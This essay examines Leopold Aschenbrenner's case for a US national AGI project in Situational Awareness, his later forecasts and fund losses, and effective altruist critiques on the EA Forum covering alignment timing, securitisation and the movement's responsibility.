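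Aschenbrenner argued that an international agreement to limit superintelligence would be very unstable. He reasoned that governments would take its dangers seriously only when they believed it was close, and by then they would also believe that falling a few months behind could mean permanent defeat. Each would fear that the others were secretly racing ahead. He did leave room for a later agreement. Once the United States was clearly ahead, he suggested, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on who builds superintelligence. His argument is weaker if governments can reliably monitor large data centres, because they would have less reason to fear cheating, and a pause would look less naive.

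Aschenbrenner was still open to modest rules. When Patel asked him in their interview about safety regulation and the scaling policies that AI companies adopt voluntarily, he treated both as ways to keep options open. A scaling policy is a promise to add safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. Someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous gives up little by agreeing to one, because it takes effect only if the danger appears.

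Aschenbrenner turned to the national security state partly because he thought no startup could keep its secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also did not trust a few chief executives to control the most powerful weapon ever built. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with the companies as contractors, and insisted on a sane chain of command. In a passage that The Free Press quotes, he predicted that "national security forces not seen in half a century will be unleashed".

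The US government has not behaved as Aschenbrenner hoped. He had asked, rhetorically, whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the UAE. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Others may think the sales wise, but on his assumptions they are a serious mistake by the institution he wanted to put in charge.

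### From Burke to a national project

His fear of tyranny had not changed since "Burkean Longtermism". Even in the 2023 essay he worried that uncertainty about alignment might stop America from deploying AI when it needed to "beat China".

His attitude to rivalry had changed. *Situational Awareness* is built around the fear between countries that Shulman found missing from the growth model. Aschenbrenner in effect accepted Shulman's premise, but argued that a country with a long enough lead can weigh safety against speed much as the model's single planner does. But the lead only makes caution possible, and a president who is 18 months ahead of China may still prefer a quick victory to six months of alignment research.

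The national project is harder to reconcile with his Burkean principles. He had distrusted grand plans and preferred trial and error, but now he wanted one government to direct the most important technology in history, based on a forecast that trends would continue for a few more years. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argues that the plan requires "extremely precise and correct behavior by a giant government bureaucracy".

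Burke himself suggests the best defence. He hated the French revolutionaries' attempt to redesign society, but he urged Britain to keep fighting revolutionary France. He saw no contradiction, because he wanted the state to use its power to protect what people had inherited. Aschenbrenner could say the same about an American project to keep a dictator from getting superintelligence first. He could add that he was predicting government control as much as recommending it. If somebody is going to control superintelligence, a Burkean has good reason to prefer a constitutional government that has had courts and elections for two centuries to a company such as OpenAI, which was founded in 2015.

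This is a good reason to prefer the government to a startup, but a weaker reason to hurry. Courts and elections take years to correct mistakes, while Aschenbrenner expected the decisive period to last months and much of the work to be secret. The American constitution has also never had to restrain a president with an army of obedient machines. Soldiers and officials have traditionally been able to refuse an unlawful order. That safeguard would disappear if alignment succeeded in his 2023 sense, where AI does whatever its operator says. He would need AIs that obey the law even if their operator orders them to break it. Those would be harder to build, and people would have to agree beforehand on what the law requires.

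### His views since 2024

In an investor letter of more than 160 pages, dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner says he now expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The Tencent News writer 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up its own development so much that 2027 alone will bring roughly three years' worth of progress. He concedes that researchers who produce 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. He thinks this will slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

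These forecasts make alignment more urgent by his own reasoning, since he warned in 2023 that short timelines would mean serious trouble unless efforts to solve the problem improved. It is harder to tell whether he still worries about it as much. His promise to investors that his fund would never again face "existential risk" referred to bankruptcy, so it isn't evidence either way.

His view of the 2026 campaign to pace AI development is also unclear. Going by *Situational Awareness*, he could support a delay if American companies were secure and well ahead, but would oppose one that let China catch up. Christiano has a similar fear of theft and wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. Aschenbrenner rejected an indefinite pause, but this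 one would end once the companies had that protection, and it might preserve the American lead he cares about.

The remarks Lutz reports from Stephen Witt's November 2026 New Yorker profile are mostly about work and power. Aschenbrenner told Witt that swarms of AI agents would soon do most white-collar work and give enormous leverage to the few people who direct them. He has predicted economic growth of more than 10% a year, although in 2021 he thought talk of 20% was crazy. The worry about concentrated power is consistent with his old fear of tyranny. Longtermists could share that worry, but it doesn't require longtermism because the danger could come within the next decade.

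Aschenbrenner is not known to have explicitly renounced effective altruism or longtermism. In 2024 he attacked the forecasts and policies of doomers, a label that fits only some effective altruists. All of his opinions in *Situational Awareness* are compatible with longtermism.

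## How effective altruist writers responded to Situational Awareness

Many effective altruists who shared Aschenbrenner's concern for the long-run future said on the EA Forum in the summer of 2024 that he had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. Anyone can open an account there, and the movement has no official position on *Situational Awareness*, so it matters who wrote each reply. One critic worked for MIRI, whose research Aschenbrenner had dismissed a year earlier, and another didn't believe that AGI was coming soon. The series also had admirers, including a member who shared it on the forum and called it "really excellent".

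### Whether alignment will arrive in time

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, agreed with much of the series. He thought superintelligence was more likely 5 or 15 years away than 50, though he found many holes in Aschenbrenner's arguments for this. He agreed that mistakes could kill everyone and that AI companies protected their research badly. He also praised Aschenbrenner for describing the danger candidly, which he thought public writers on the subject almost never did.

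Aschenbrenner and Bensinger disagreed about whether anyone would learn to control superintelligence in time. Aschenbrenner admitted that "muddling through" on alignment was in some sense a terrible plan, but thought it might be the only one available. Bensinger replied that controllable superintelligence was a far more speculative idea than superintelligence. In his view, a country that builds superintelligence before learning to control it gets a doomsday device and no military advantage.

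He wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans until researchers understand it far better. If some governments weren't ready for that, he proposed confining the most advanced AI development to a few monitored computing centres, so that it would at least be possible to stop later. The same terms would apply to every country that signed, with no exceptions for governments.

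Bensinger argued in the comments that his proposed ban would require less of governments. They routinely ban things and copy each other's laws, whereas Aschenbrenner's project needs a bureaucracy to solve a series of scientific problems within a few years and get nearly all of them right. He added that the project could fail even if the government did everything Aschenbrenner wanted. If superintelligence needed much less computing power than expected, the United States could not keep it to itself. But the same discovery would undermine Bensinger's ban, because a small computing centre that inspectors had missed could then break it.

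Another participant thought the choice between the plans depended mainly on how likely catastrophe is. Aschenbrenner had put the chance at 5% in 2023, according to a LessWrong commenter, and the participant took MIRI's figure to be about 90%. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a 50% chance of success, success removes the danger, and failure wastes the American lead and adds ten percentage points to the risk. If the project alone carries a 5% risk, the campaign raises it to 7.5%, but if the project carries a 90% risk, the campaign lowers it to 50%. The two plans are equally dangerous when the project's risk is 10%, so people can be much more optimistic than MIRI and still prefer to try for a ban. But the numbers for the campaign are guesses, and the calculation leaves out Aschenbrenner's other fear, that a dictator might get superintelligence first.

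### Whether the evidence supports the forecast

*Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness* is a more sceptical reply by a self-described "AI pessimist" from outside the AI safety community. "AI pessimist" here means someone who sees no evidence that AGI is near.

The author objected to Aschenbrenner's unit of progress, which is orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute". Training a model with ten times as many calculations adds one order of magnitude, and so does an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the calculations. Aschenbrenner also counts what he calls unhobbling, improvements such as letting a model use tools or write out its reasoning, by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same gain.

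The author called the unit "made up". A commenter replied that people can count calculations and measure the efficiency of algorithms, and that Aschenbrenner had admitted his estimates for unhobbling were rough. The author then conceded that the improvements were real and that "made up" was a poor choice of words, but doubted that the improvements would keep multiplying. The criticism of the charts is fair, because the total is only as reliable as the unhobbling guess it includes, and we can't infer how much more a model can do from a tenfold increase in effective compute alone.

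Aschenbrenner also estimated that people think at about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and used this figure to convert computing power into a number of human workers. The author pointed out that Aschenbrenner gave no source for the figure and that thought involves more than an inner monologue. If human thought were equivalent to 1,000 tokens a minute, the same computers would replace only a tenth as many people.

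The author's most serious doubt was about learning. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, but a preschooler can learn to become an AI researcher, whereas GPT-2 could not plan its own education. The author also asked why ten thousand copies of GPT-4 couldn't already do AI research, if the model was as clever as a bright high-school student and the research was as straightforward as Aschenbrenner claimed. This was a good question in 2024, and Aschenbrenner's answer, that the models were still hobbled, was hard to test.

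The answer looks much better in December 2026. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The author's claim that no system showed any sign of general intelligence can no longer be defended. The criticism of the unit still holds, since a forecast can come true even if the forecaster measured progress badly.

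Some of Aschenbrenner's industrial predictions have also held up. Dubach counts more than 250 gigawatts of new gas power in development in the United States, and notes that the chipmaker AMD later reaffirmed the $400 billion market forecast Aschenbrenner had cited.

The author also complained that the series reads like nationalist propaganda. Aschenbrenner wrote as if China could get advanced AI only by stealing it, although Chinese researchers had contributed many of the results that American companies use. He ignored Europe, which had just passed a law regulating AI. The author thought this would alienate researchers outside the United States. The author also thought the claim that a few hundred insiders alone understand what is coming sounded like a conspiracy theory. The author worried that this style would make a strange-sounding warning easier to dismiss, but did not accuse Aschenbrenner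 of bad faith.

People who agreed with Aschenbrenner's forecasts also disliked his style. A forum member called jacobjacob, who planned around similar timelines, had an "allergic reaction" to the hints that readers could join an elite and get rich. He thought the community would have shunned anyone who wrote this way in 2016. Joseph Miller replied that most of the offending statements were factual claims, and that anyone who thought them false should explain why. Another commenter made a similar objection to the "questionable narratives" post, arguing that calling a narrative questionable doesn't refute it. Both commenters are right that tone is weak evidence about whether AGI is near, but it is better evidence about how readers will react, which was the post's main concern.

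### Whether the warning helps to create the race

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought many of Aschenbrenner's observations were correct but warned that "maps pull the territory". He meant that if influential people expect a race, they will prepare for one and so bring it about. He thought that even Aschenbrenner's proposed solutions made catastrophe more likely, and he did not accept the defence that Aschenbrenner was only being realistic.

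In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman (2024), who works on existential risk, developed this worry into a full argument, starting from a theory in international relations called securitisation. According to the theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees. Extraordinary measures then seem justified. Futerman gives the example of a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the plant. But if a missile fired from across the border killed five people there, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility, even though fewer people had died.

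His next premise comes from Nathan Sears, a political scientist who finished a doctoral thesis on threats to humanity in 2023 and died soon after. Sears studied ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In each, some people argued that the danger threatened everyone and that states should restrain themselves together, which Sears called macrosecuritisation. Others presented the issue as a threat to their own nation, which therefore had to stay ahead of its rivals. He called this national securitisation. Sears found that when national securitisation won, the great powers usually failed to deal with the danger and often made it worse. After the Second World War, for example, the American and Soviet governments feared losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb, and plans for international control of atomic energy failed.

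Futerman then argued that Aschenbrenner was promoting national securitisation. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the series and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner also wrote of an "existential race" with China, which presents China as the threat, whereas Futerman thought the threat was superintelligence. Finally, he argued that experts influence how governments see such dangers, as scientists did with the ozone hole and nuclear winter. He concluded that the AI safety community should reject Aschenbrenner's framing and promote one focused on protecting all of humanity.

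He added that fear of a rival may also prevent the caution that Aschenbrenner hoped a lead would allow. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and Americans later worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might defeat even a nuclear deterrent. If so, a nuclear power that sees its rival getting close to building it also has a reason to attack first.

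Sears's cases give only moderate support to the claim that framing is decisive. Governments could phase out ozone-damaging chemicals without giving up a weapon, which may be why cooperation succeeded. Nuclear weapons offered a military advantage, which could explain both the nationalist framing and the failure to cooperate. Biological weapons, one of the partial successes, are an imperfect precedent because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and secretly ran a large programme anyway. Aschenbrenner expects this kind of cheating with AI.

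Stephen Clare, a researcher who had worked at the EA organisation Founders Pledge, made a related objection in the comments. He said Futerman neglected incentives and treated the choice as one between narratives. Aschenbrenner had claimed that a treaty would be unstable and that a Western lead would better preserve freedom and political experimentation. Clare argued that these claims are empirical and that a critic has to show they are false. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead so that people with different values could flourish, and had denied wanting this simply because American values are better.

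Futerman admitted he had missed the paragraph on treaties. He also accepted that his argument would not convince someone who already believed cooperation is very difficult, alignment fairly easy and American leadership the most important goal. But he thought Aschenbrenner had barely defended those beliefs, and that acting on them could make cooperation harder than it needed to be.

Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation. Elsewhere on the forum, he counted about 140 words on the subject in the 160 pages of Situational Awareness. He suggested that inspections and controls built into chips might make cheating difficult. He also suggested that countries could agree on narrower issues without a global pause, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. But he still wanted Futerman to show that national securitisation is more dangerous overall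 than trying to cooperate and failing, since a failed attempt could spread dangerous technology or entrench authoritarian rule.

I would put the point of contact between them this way: incentives depend partly on what each side expects the other to do.

 

Futerman is right that influential essays can change incentives, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race, even if the belief is false. But essays cannot make a treaty verifiable, and without reliable inspections a government may fear cheating no matter how its experts describe the danger. The framing has also had less effect on policy than Futerman feared, since the Trump administration later approved the Gulf chip sales.

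Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Futerman that Aschenbrenner was wrong to call his strategy inevitable, because Aschenbrenner had not properly considered the alternatives. But Herd did not accept Futerman's conclusion. He thought Aschenbrenner was more likely right than wrong about the best course of action, though he stressed his own uncertainty.

### The fund and its incentives

Chana Messinger, who has worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, wrote on the forum in 2024 that the fund made her nervous. She worried that Aschenbrenner and his investors would profit from faster progress towards AGI, even at the expense of safety. She also thought that trying to stay ahead of China while profiting from the effort could intensify a race when cooperation might still be possible. She wrote that investors such as Collison seemed more interested in economic and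 technological progress than in the risks of AI.

She softened several of these points. She credited Aschenbrenner with turning down OpenAI equity because he would not sign a non-disclosure agreement. She became less worried about a race after reading Mowshowitz's explanation that Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to avoid a close contest, and she thought the added risk would be low if that lead came mainly from better security. She also saw possible benefits, because AI safety needed more donors and the fund might give Aschenbrenner a better understanding of the industry. She expected his influence on governments to matter more than his investments.

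Aschenbrenner built the fund up to a peak of $45 billion, according to Son, by betting borrowed money on companies that make AI chips and run data centres. In July 2026 those shares fell, lenders demanded more collateral, and he sold the fund's public holdings to the trading firm Citadel at a discount. Reported losses range from $30 billion to $35 billion, with The Free Press giving the higher figure.

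Forum members disagreed about how bad the fund's losses were. One wrote that it had "imploded" because it had borrowed too much. Another replied that it was still up 80% on the year and seemed to have kept its stake in Anthropic. Both descriptions can be true, because investors' returns depended on when they joined. Based on the third-quarter figure that Dina reports, someone who invested at the start of July would have lost 65% by the end of September.

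A third commenter rejected the comparison with FTX and saw no lessons for effective altruism, since the fund did not seem to be an EA venture. The commenter was right to distinguish the two cases. Bankman-Fried took customers' money without their consent, whereas Aschenbrenner's investors had chosen to let him take risks, though they may not have known how large. There is also no sign that EA charities had budgeted around his profits, as many had around the Future Fund's grants.

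Messinger's worry about incentives is still relevant after the loss. In November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, including a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. A long pause in AI development would probably reduce the value of that stake. This is a reason to check Aschenbrenner's arguments against a pause with particular care, though it doesn't show that his opinions are insincere, because he argued for American leadership before he had a fund.

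### Whether effective altruism is answerable for him

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Larks (2024) shared the news on the EA Forum in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. A member called sapphire wrote that they had been crying about it all day and added, "And we contributed to this." Sapphire noted that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's series, but thought the groundwork had begun before he was involved.

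Others denied responsibility. Michael Dickens thought the commission's recommendations were very bad but did not feel he had contributed to them. A member called akash thought Aschenbrenner had probably influenced the commission, but asked whether effective altruists had made him write about China as he did. In akash's view, most effective altruists opposed anything that might start a war between great powers.

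Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that a significant part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from EA and the AI safety community. He doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the series without them, or without the mentorship of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy. Habryka knew the community well but was also one of its harshest critics, and had written earlier that year that he wished it would disband. A commenter in the same discussion accepted his account of the influence but denied that it made the whole movement blameworthy. The commenter noted that physicists in the 1930s made the atomic bomb possible, and that better ethical norms among them might not have prevented it.

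A harsher critic said the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it should have expected some of them to ignore the warnings and try to build it first. Someone replied, "Should I lie to people?" and added that many in the movement had kept quiet about what AI could do, so critics could not blame everyone equally.

Many people in AI policy, including effective altruists, had supported American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The economist Karthik Tadepalli argued that such restrictions are enough to start an arms race, because they are a declaration of hostility and push the two economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose. Habryka would not go that far, but he also thought the restrictions made a race more likely. If Tadepalli and Habryka are right, some effective altruists directly helped to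 cause the rivalry through policies they supported, regardless of what Aschenbrenner wrote.

The case for blaming the movement for Aschenbrenner's influence is weaker. Nobody in the discussion showed that the commission took its proposal from him, and one participant guessed that Ivanka Trump sharing his series might matter more than the commission. Effective altruists probably helped persuade him that AI could be dangerous, and they gave him colleagues and a platform. But his worry about China goes back to "Burkean Longtermism" and has roots outside the movement.
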